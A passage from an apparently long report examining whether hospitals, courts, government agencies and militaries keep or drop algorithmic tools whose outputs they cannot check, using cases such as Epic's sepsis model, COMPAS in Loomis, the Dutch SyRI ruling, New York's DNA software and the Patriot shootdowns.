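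Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The first was a form of logistic regression with fixed weights, while the second combines many decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits to four health systems. The second version was better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

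The table shows how the new version performed when the researchers set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. In the precision column, a flagged patient counts as correct if sepsis developed later in the same stay. In the last column, an individual alert counts as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours.

| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Precision per patient | Alerts per correct alert |
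|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

A score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but nowhere else, so staff who moved between hospitals would have had to relearn what a score meant. The 60% figure also somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases caught. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so 60% of the remaining cases is about 42% of the total.

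The researchers tested the new version after it had gone live, which may have inflated its measured accuracy. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so if an alert prompted a doctor to order both, the patient could count as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study shows that the new version is more accurate, but not that it is useful, because it did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

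Staff can check an individual alert by examining the patient and ordering tests. Wong and colleagues recommend bedside screening by nurses and team discussions to separate true alarms from false ones. They also suggest suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. With 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one, the main obstacle to checking is staff time rather than secrecy.

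Few hospitals seem to have given up Epic's automated sepsis alerts in response to the poor results. Wong and colleagues report company figures showing that 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 organizations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study. Michigan's own health system was using the first version to trigger alerts when it switched to the second in November 2024, more than three years after its researchers published the unfavorable results.

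These figures are evidence against the view that hospitals readily abandon tools they cannot audit. The first version was closed and had weak results in outside evaluations, so hospitals had a reason to drop it besides its secrecy. But it was built into the record system they already used, and dropping it would have left them without an alert unless they had a replacement. Wong and colleagues note that they could not test both versions silently before the switch because the sites depended on the alerts for patient care.

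Michigan's replacement of the first version most closely fits the grade "contradicted", because its researchers had audited the model and knew its weaknesses. Wong and colleagues do not give the health systems' reasons for switching, so the audit may not have caused the change. The second version was also no easier to understand, since a collection of decision trees is generally harder to read than a weighted sum, and Epic kept this version proprietary too. Seeing how a score arose was therefore probably not the health systems' main concern. They gained accuracy and the ability to tune the model to their own patients.

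Researchers from Northwell Health in New York later combined 22 outside studies of several Epic prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that no tool had an average AUC above 0.79 and that the averages were consistently lower than Epic's own figures. The paper, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, gives the sepsis model an AUC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, a fair objection given the results for the second version. It added that it already advises customers to validate and customize the tools locally.

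Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 study of American hospitals by Nong and colleagues, write that health systems commonly put sepsis prediction tools into use without validating them internally. A hospital could validate a new model by running it in the background for a few months, hiding its scores from staff, and comparing them with what happened to patients. All four health systems had the means to do this, since they kept calculating the first version's scores in the background after the second version had taken over the alerts.

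## Case records from courts and police

Courts and public agencies that take away someone's liberty, job or privacy face stricter rules than a hospital, which can act on a sepsis alert without first proving to the patient that it is correct. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process generally entitles the affected person to know the evidence and answer it. European human rights law requires safeguards against arbitrary interference with private life. A score that the affected person cannot check may therefore be unlawful, even if the institution using it is satisfied with it.

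Courts treated this problem differently in three rulings between 2016 and 2020. The first ruling concerned a tool used by a court, and the other two concerned tools used by a school district and a national government.

### A secret score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with being the driver in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The presentence report included scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's risk assessment tool, which rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

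Northpointe treats the weights in COMPAS as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued on appeal that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information, because he could not test the scores. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed. The court reasoned that the COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including 12 earlier arrests, and that he could have challenged any wrong answers. He had also seen the same report as the judge and could argue that other facts made the scores inaccurate.

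Loomis could therefore check the inputs but not what the software did with them. If COMPAS gave his arrests twice the weight they deserved, his score could be wrong even if every input was correct. The lawyers disagreed about how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis said that it counted as a risk factor, while the state said that the software only compared men with men and women with women. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief about the tool.

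Outsiders had audited COMPAS without seeing its weights, with mixed results. A 2012 study in New York found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, but a 2010 study found that its general scale met the usual standard and its violence scale did not. Nobody had completed a validation study in Wisconsin.

The court declined to judge this research. It required any sentencing report with a COMPAS score to include written warnings that the weights are secret, that Wisconsin has not validated the tool, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies raise questions about racial disparities, and that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether supervision in the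 community would be safe, but it cannot be the determining factor, and they must support the sentence with reasons independent of the score.

Under these conditions, courts may use the tool, but it can have little effect on sentences. If the other reasons must be sufficient by themselves, the score can matter only when they would support more than one sentence. The trial judge said afterwards that Loomis's sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the score had received "little or no weight". The challenge failed partly because the judge had barely relied on the score. Since Wisconsin did not withdraw the tool, the case has no attribution grade.

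A warning does little to help a judge verify a score, because it gives reasons for doubt but no way to check whether the doubt is justified in a particular case.

### Houston's teachers

Houston's school district used secret scores from SAS software to rate its teachers. Low scores were an official ground for not renewing a contract, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether the teachers had a fair chance to contest their scores.

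The district admitted that it did not verify or audit the scores and that no teacher could reproduce one. The teachers' expert had also failed to do so, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get. Mistakes were hard to correct because the software compared teachers with one another. To fix one teacher's data, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed all the other scores.

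The Texas court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples had since been destroyed, and an appeals court held that the controllers should have had the chance to test them independently. The Texas court thought teachers were entitled to the same opportunity.

The legal defect was that teachers could not verify that their scores were accurate, by which the court meant that SAS had calculated them correctly, by its own method and from the right data. The district won on the separate question of whether the scores measured good teaching. The Constitution allows a public employer to use a "blunt tool", and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

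The court would not make SAS reveal its trade secrets. It reasoned that if an agency cannot use a secret algorithm fairly in decisions about people's jobs, the agency has to give up the policy. The agency can then either find a tool that people can check or stop using the secret one to dismiss employees.

Houston had ended its contract for the software the year before the ruling, so the ruling did not cause that decision. The district told the court that it was still considering its options, including the SAS product. The grade for ending the contract therefore remains "inferred by outsiders". The ruling was also only a partial victory for the teachers, since the court allowed their fair-procedure claim to continue but dismissed their other claims.

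The two sides settled in October 2017 (Loewus 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who could not independently test or challenge them. That narrower commitment counts as "sole stated reason", though the district made it to end a lawsuit and the description comes from the union's side.

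### The Dutch fraud-detection system

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labor law. It linked the records of several agencies, gave people points for risk indicators, and flagged those above a cut-off for possible investigation. The government kept the indicators, the model and the data secret. It had no duty to tell people that it had flagged them, although they could ask.

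The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life because the system's use was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, and they did not demand proof in advance that SyRI worked.

The government told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree and that an inspectorate had validated it. The judges could verify neither claim because the law gave them no access to the model or the validation. They also could not tell whether SyRI singled out people with low incomes or an immigrant background. If the government's description was right, only secrecy kept the judges from checking the model, since anyone can follow a simple decision tree on paper.

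An unpublished audit was of little help to the government because neither the court nor the people whose records SyRI processed could check the system, though the government's inspectors may have been able to check it thoroughly.

The grade is "one of several stated reasons", because the court also cited principles limiting how much personal data a government may collect and for what purposes. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal. It also says that Rotterdam and some other municipalities had stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, so the grade for those withdrawals is at best "inferred by outsiders". The claimants argued that SyRI had produced few results, so it is unclear whether the Netherlands lost a useful tool.

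| Ruling | Who used the tool | What the affected person could check | What the court required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis, 2016 | A sentencing court | The answers entered and the resulting scores | Warnings to the judge, and other reasons that support the sentence |
| Houston teachers, 2017 | A school district | A list of their students and a general description of the method | A real chance to test the score before losing a job over it |
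| SyRI, 2020 | The Dutch government | Almost nothing | A law with enough transparency to let people verify how they were assessed |

The cases arose under different laws, so the table doesn't describe a single legal standard. But in the two American cases, how much weight the score carried mattered. The Texas court described Loomis as a case in which the score had not determined the outcome. An agency can therefore reduce its legal risk by making a tool easier to check or by giving it less influence, and the second is often cheaper.

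### New York's DNA software

Crime laboratories often use software to interpret DNA samples that contain material from several people, such as a swab from a shared gun. New York City's medical examiner's office developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, in 2010. According to ProPublica, the office used it in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017.

The program's output was a likelihood ratio:

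likelihood ratio = P(DNA results if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA results if the suspect did not).

A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution, and one below 1 supports the defense. The medical examiner described ratios from 10 to 100 as "moderate" support and those above 1,000 as "very strong". The program calculated a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplied them to get the overall ratio.

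For more than five years the office refused to let defense experts examine the code, even if a court order required them to keep it confidential. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge, ordered the office to give the code to the defense in the case of Kevin Johnson. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that Caproni considered the code relevant to whether the DNA evidence should be admitted.

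The experts found a function the office had not disclosed. It dropped a locus from the calculation if the frequencies of the DNA variants found there added up to at least 97% in any of four reference populations. This contradicted the method the office had described in sworn testimony and published papers.

At a locus where nearly everyone carries some of the variants found in the sample, a match means little, but a mismatch can be strong evidence for the defense. Suppose 14 loci give a combined likelihood ratio of 50 and the fifteenth gives 0.01. Multiplying them gives 0.5, which slightly favors the suspect. If the program drops the fifteenth locus, it reports 50, or "moderate" support for the prosecution.

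In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran the program with and without the function on 439 DNA mixtures of known composition, which the medical examiner had prepared for its own validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them, about 24%. When they compared 40 of the affected mixtures with the DNA of people who had not contributed to them, the function skewed results toward wrongly including those people.

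Two of the authors worked for public defense organizations, but the test used the laboratory's own samples. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the office had meant to disadvantage defendants. Their results do not show how many of the 1,350 cases would have ended differently.

A state commission had approved the program based on the validation study. But the office took it offline soon after its launch in April 2011, modified it, and brought it back in June without reporting the change. An official later said no report was necessary because the method had not changed. The office therefore apparently did most of its casework with a program that differed from the one the commission had approved. A new validation study might have exposed the difference, but nobody outside the office knew to ask for one.

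ProPublica reported that the office had already announced it would switch to another program, STRmix, in 2017. The office had retired the old program by the time journalists asked Judge Caproni to make its code public. She agreed in October 2017, and ProPublica then published the code. Publication therefore cannot have caused the switch, though the confidential review in 2016 may have contributed to it.

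STRmix is a commercial product from developers in New Zealand and Australia, and the FBI was already using it. Its code is not public, while anyone can now read the code of the program that New York retired. The switch therefore did not make the laboratory's software more open to the public.

The closest grade is "contradicted", because the medical examiner had written the program and could inspect all of it. The office used it for years even though defendants could not check it, and secrecy probably helped keep it in use by hiding the flaw.

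### Published and secret risk scores

If secrecy deterred institutions from using risk scores, open tools should spread more widely than closed ones. The Public Safety Assessment, which helps American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, is an open tool that can be compared with COMPAS. It uses nine facts, such as the defendant's age and earlier failures to appear in court, and its developers publish the points for each. Unlike Loomis's lawyer, a defense lawyer in these cases can recalculate the score by hand and see which facts raised it.

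New Jersey and Kentucky adopted the Public Safety Assessment statewide. Its openness is one attraction, but it is also free, and staff can complete it from records alone, whereas COMPAS also draws on an interview. COMPAS spread widely despite its secrecy. Wisconsin's corrections department chose it for the whole state in 2012, and agencies in New York, California and Florida also used it.

The Massachusetts commission that considered risk scores for bail decisions objected to proprietary tools. The Public Safety Assessment would have met that objection, but the commission recommended against using any tool, which is further evidence that openness was not decisive. This case is graded "one of several stated reasons".

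Agencies may also gain little accuracy from a secret formula. Abrahamson's opinion in the Loomis case cites a 2014 study in which a model that used only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that result holds generally, a corrections department could switch to a sum that anyone can check and lose almost no accuracy.

Police in Durham, England, stopped using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which they had developed with researchers at the University of Cambridge. The tool sorted people in custody by their risk of reoffending over the next two years, and officers used the result to help decide who could join a rehabilitation program instead of facing prosecution. It combined the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, so an officer could not have traced a forecast by hand, but the force had the data to test the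 tool's accuracy.

The only reason Redden and colleagues record for ending use of the tool is that it was no longer supported. The closest grade for this case is "Contradicted", though such a brief explanation could cover several problems. The Wisconsin court noted that risk tools need regular retesting as populations change. A force that cannot afford the retesting gradually loses its ability to check a tool it once understood.

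### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party that calls an expert witness to show that the testimony rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. The rule does not clearly apply when someone presents an AI system's output without an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an example from the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin, who says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

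In August 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts the federal evidence rules, published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. The rule would have held "machine-generated" evidence to the same standards as an expert's testimony. The committee later revised the text, but in May 2026 it recommended no action for now because it wanted to hear from technology specialists first (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium, scheduled for October 2026, on whether the rule is needed. No version is in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date it could take effect more than three years away.

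Supporters of a rule on AI evidence offered without experts, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that parties were already presenting such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Some opponents saw no problem yet. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) endorses the aim but argues that the proposed text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. One fear was that the rule would encourage lawyers to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

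Roth's reply is convincing, because a rule that demands proof of reliability is stricter than no rule, but it doesn't settle how judges would apply the standard to systems they don't understand. Bellin instead favors using the rule against hearsay, which restricts testimony about statements made outside court. The committee doubted that this rule would apply, since the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

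Commenters also disagreed about what should count as a check. Some wanted an expert in every case, while others thought good validation tests should be enough. The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

In a note to the draft, the committee advises judges that they should usually find a system's reliability not established if nobody can explain how it reached its result. A party could still establish reliability by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show that its error rate is low. In the terms of the medical debate that Holm describes, the committee would make the Explanation View the default and allow the Validation View as an alternative. The committee also suggests asking whether independent evaluators have access to the system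 and whether anyone can reproduce its output. The New York medical examiner would have found both questions hard to answer before 2016.

The rule would address only a small part of the problem. It would apply to federal trials, but Loomis was sentenced in a state court, and evidence rules generally do not govern sentencing anyway. It also would not cover school districts' decisions about whom to dismiss or welfare agencies' decisions about whom to investigate.

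## Case records from militaries

Armed forces classify much of what they learn about their own tools, whereas court challenges to secret tools usually produce public rulings. Four American cases have usable public records because of fatal accidents, a leaked memo, and officials who chose to discuss their work. These cases can show why a force resisted or restricted a particular tool, but not how often armed forces abandon tools they cannot check. If analysts stopped using a classified targeting program because they couldn't verify its outputs, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

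Algorithmic tools are also unusually hard to check in military use. An air defense crew may have only seconds to decide whether to fire. Real engagements are rare, so there are few known outcomes to test a tool against. Adversaries also change the conditions. Unlike patients with sepsis, they can try to defeat the software that looks for them by hiding missiles, building decoys or feeding false data to a sensor.

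Soldiers or officials may distrust a tool because they cannot verify that its software is secure against intruders, because they cannot tell whether a particular output is right, or because tests or accidents have shown that it makes a certain error. Only the inability to check an output strictly fits the pattern this report examines. A known error is nearly the opposite, because somebody had to check the tool to find it.

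### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors. It needs an operator's authorization to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which goes beyond decision support. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two aircraft that the software had classified as missiles, killing three aircrew. The software had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

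The crews could hardly have checked these classifications. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, puts the decision time in the Tornado case at under 10 seconds. Operational tests had shown the Army before the war that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but this information never reached crew training. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question.

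The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, published a short summary of its investigation and kept the full report classified. The summary says misclassification was especially dangerous because Patriot crews engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software recognized all nine missiles but mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. It would raise 41 false alarms, and only 18% of its missile alerts would be correct. In a war with 900 missiles and the same number of flights, 96% of its alerts would be correct. The board thought that training crews to trust the software suited a heavy missile attack but not the war they were in.

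Nine of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units were against real missiles. This precision of 82% was higher than that of any of the child welfare or sepsis tools. The Army still considered the rate of friendly fire unacceptable, because each false alarm that led to a launch could kill a friendly crew.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had units put their launchers on standby, so the software could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley (2017) infers in *Patriot Wars* that they wanted a "second look" at each target. The precaution failed when radar interference created a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare to fire, and the first available launcher fired automatically. The interceptor found no missile and hit the F/A-18.

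The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, then barred units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get permission. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, so the Air Force had restricted a useful system.

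The Air Force's restriction is graded "contradicted" because it followed two known, fatal errors. The earlier standby order is graded "inferred by outsiders" because the explanation for it, a wish for another look, comes from Hawley. In both cases, the crews' inability to check the software helps explain why the errors killed people, but the crews responded by following the software rather than ignoring it.

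The Army later trained crews to check individual classifications by querying the system before accepting them. It also tested a larger command post meant to give commanders a fuller picture before they fired. During the test of the new command post and upgraded software, Hawley found that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". Neither step restored the units' former authority, and the Air Force still controlled every Patriot shot in 2017.

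### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have blacked out in a hard turn. The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up sharply and returns control to the pilot. Engineers began work on it in 1984, but operational F-16s did not get it until 2014. Slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describe "fierce resistance from the pilot community".

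Pilots had some reason to object. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that earlier systems, which only warned of terrain, gave so many unnecessary warnings that pilots turned them off. Those systems were decision-support tools, and pilots abandoned them over a known error. Taking control of the aircraft at the wrong moment would be a worse error than giving a false warning.

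The engineers therefore measured when a recovery would feel premature. Test pilots flew toward terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit, and rated their anxiety. The engineers concluded that an automatic recovery should begin no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so if the system activates, the pilot has probably not seen the danger.

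Auto-GCAS is most valuable when nobody can check its individual decisions, such as when the pilot is unconscious, so its designers had to do the checking in advance.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The main reason was that it gave almost no false alarms. The pilots also said that it had been reliable in test flights and that its recovery maneuver matched their own training. They valued two arrows on the display that move together as the aircraft approaches the point of activation. The arrows let a conscious pilot anticipate the system's next action and compare it with the view outside, but they don't show the calculation behind it. These pilots had helped develop the system, so ordinary squadron pilots may have been harder to convince.

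Distrust only partly explains the delay. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that combat systems often had a higher funding priority than safety systems, and that some decision-makers believed good pilots don't crash. In 1996, after the Air Force money had run out, the developers looked abroad and found a partner in Sweden. The program recovered after the Secretary of Defense ordered in 2003 that accidents be halved. A later study found that ground warnings had not reduced this kind of crash and that fighters could meet the target only with automatic recovery.

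The closest grade for the Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system is "contradicted", because the recorded objections concern false alarms, loss of control and money, and the Air Force was able to test the system thoroughly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives totals of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Pilots can still switch the system off. The forecasting experiments suggest that keeping some control makes people more willing to accept automation, but the interviews don't establish that it had that effect here.

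### A targeting algorithm outside its training data

An experimental Air Force target-recognition program worked well under ideal conditions, when its sensor viewed the scene at a slant and it had to find only one surface-to-surface missile. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said its accuracy was about 25%, according to Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

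Simpson was more worried that the program had been 90% confident. An analyst who believed that figure would have expected 10 errors in 100 outputs and got about 75. Stated confidence cannot replace checking each case, because it comes from the same model and can fail under the same conditions. An analyst with time could compare the output with the original image, but a commander who saw only a target list and a percentage could not.

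Simpson blamed the training data. The Air Force cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle, whereas developers of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians. Some developers fill the gap with artificial images, but these may not closely resemble what a sensor will record in war.

A tool-level audit exposed this error. Simpson did not think it was a reason to stop developing such programs. If the Air Force dropped this one, the grade would be "contradicted".

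### The Army's command network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army platform that combines data from many military systems and runs applications, some using AI, for planning, tracking units and directing fire. The defense company Anduril leads one version, with Palantir and other partners. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote a memo rating it "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quotes the memo's statement that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure".

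The memo objected that any authorized user could open all the applications and data, regardless of clearance, and that no log recorded what users did. The platform also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws that still needed assessment.

The memo's reported concerns are all about security, and they do not include commanders being unable to tell whether a recommended target or route was right. The two problems can overlap, since an intruder who alters the data could make a good algorithm produce bad recommendations. But even a perfectly secure platform could produce recommendations that nobody could check.

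Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform. Leonel Garciga, Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing risks. The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, wanted officials to raise such concerns in conversation, saying that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business", according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). Conversations might get flaws fixed sooner, but they would leave auditors and later commanders with less evidence of what the Army knew.

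*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the Army had added code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews that every application goes through before it enters the platform. During one test, monitoring software quarantined an application that was behaving oddly. These measures help verify security, and the accounts come from the officials responsible for the program.

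The case has no attribution grade because the Army never stopped using the prototype. An official authorized to assess the software wrote that the Army could not verify it, and the Army responded with fixes and further testing.

### Testing and responsibility in place of checks

In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the platform's common data layer under a 10-year contract worth up to $20 billion. The following month the Army took about 10,000 soldiers to the Mojave Desert to test the system, then declared it ready to spread to other units. *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026) quotes Army Secretary Dan Driscoll as saying the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough".

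The Army moved quickly but still tested the products. *'Ready, but not done'* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that soldiers found some equipment overheated, connections dropped, and some applications lacked the data they needed. General Christopher LaNeve said the Army would "walk away" from anything that failed to perform. If it drops any products for that reason, they will be further cases of abandonment over known faults. Some soldiers also kept whiteboard maps as backups, according to Axios, because they were still learning to use the tablets, not because they doubted the outputs.

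However, the Army moved ahead before it had finished checking the system. *Army Modernization* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the Army's evaluation of a test held in January and February 2026 still listed a review of the system's vulnerabilities as future work. GAO also found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule for equipping units nor an estimate of the program's lifetime cost. In December 2025, Congress was considering a draft defense bill that would have withheld half the program's development funds until the Army submitted a report on the program, according to The Washington Times (2025).

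The published results mostly concern security, connectivity and hardware. The Army's statement and the news reports from the desert give no error rates for the AI applications' recommendations, so outsiders can't judge whether testing has replaced a commander's check of individual outputs.

In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, human planners took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools produced 10 in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the program, told reporters that for the foreseeable future a person would still have to confirm that each plan was viable.

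If a planner needed three minutes to check a plan, checking all 10 would take half an hour, almost twice as long as the staff took to write three. Checking only the first three would take nine minutes and might still save time. The benefit therefore depends mainly on how quickly people can check a plan, and a commander in a hurry has an incentive to skip the checking.

Adoption by leaders also doesn't guarantee use lower down. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* cites a Pentagon official as saying that fewer than 50,000 of the department's 3 million personnel, under 2%, used some form of AI in their work. Distrust could explain some of this low use, but so could lack of access or training.

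Patriot's history shows how testing can fail as a substitute for checking. The Army's tests revealed misclassifications, but developers and commanders assumed that crews could compensate, and Hawley reports that nobody tested that assumption. Testers treated soldiers' performance as secondary to the hardware and software. Even after the shootdowns, the request to release upgraded software mostly left out the human problems that had appeared in its trial. GAO has since recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in acquisition strategies, test iteratively and collect continuing feedback from users. These changes would help expose a bad assumption earlier, but commanders would still have to act on the results.

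Command responsibility may also fall on people who have little real control over the weapon. American policy requires "positive human control" over weapons such as Patriot, but Hawley writes that in practice this may mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crew had done what the Army trained it to do.

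In the decision model, a reprimand raises the blame for wrongly following a tool but doesn't make checking it quicker or more reliable. An officer with 10 seconds to decide can respond only by trusting the tool less, but missing a missile might bring even greater blame. Holding commanders responsible does more good when they have time to question an output and an inquiry can later establish what they saw. The NGC2 prototype of September 2025 kept no log of its users' actions, which would have made such an inquiry very difficult.

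## How radiologists, judges and call screeners treat installed tools

Researchers can rarely tell from contracts or usage logs when a tool is used in name only, so they have watched radiologists at work, interviewed judges and court staff, and compared child welfare decisions made with and without a score. Everyone they studied was free to disagree with the tool. Most received its output without reasons, yet some groups used it carefully and others ignored it.

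### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz and colleagues studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They watched the radiologists work for more than 500 hours over ten months, starting in January 2019, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses, and conducted 33 interviews. Each department had an AI tool based on neural networks, and in published tests its results were close to those of radiologists. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's output. In all three departments, the radiologist and the tool disagreed in most of the cases the researchers saw.

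Chest radiologists search CT scans for nodules, small growths in the lung that may be cancerous. A scan shows the body as a stack of thin slices, in which a nodule appears as a small white circle. Hundreds of patches of normal tissue and bone can look the same. The tool circled suspected nodules, often in places the radiologist had not flagged.

The chest radiologists then went back to the scan and scrolled through the neighboring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule ends abruptly. They also adjusted the contrast and looked at the patient's older scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Another worked out that two circles marked pieces of bone. Even when they overruled the tool, the radiologists felt surer of their diagnosis than before. When a technical fault cut off the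 tool's results, one radiologist messaged and then phoned the technician, and reluctantly finished the report without them.

The breast radiologists usually glanced at the areas the tool marked and dismissed them. Many marks were on scars or on calcifications that had not changed for years. A radiologist who was worried about an area also would not skip a biopsy just because the tool had left it unmarked. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about such an area, and a colleague judged it benign the following week. Trusting the tool might have spared the patient the extra imaging, but nobody had the long-term results to confirm that the tool was right.

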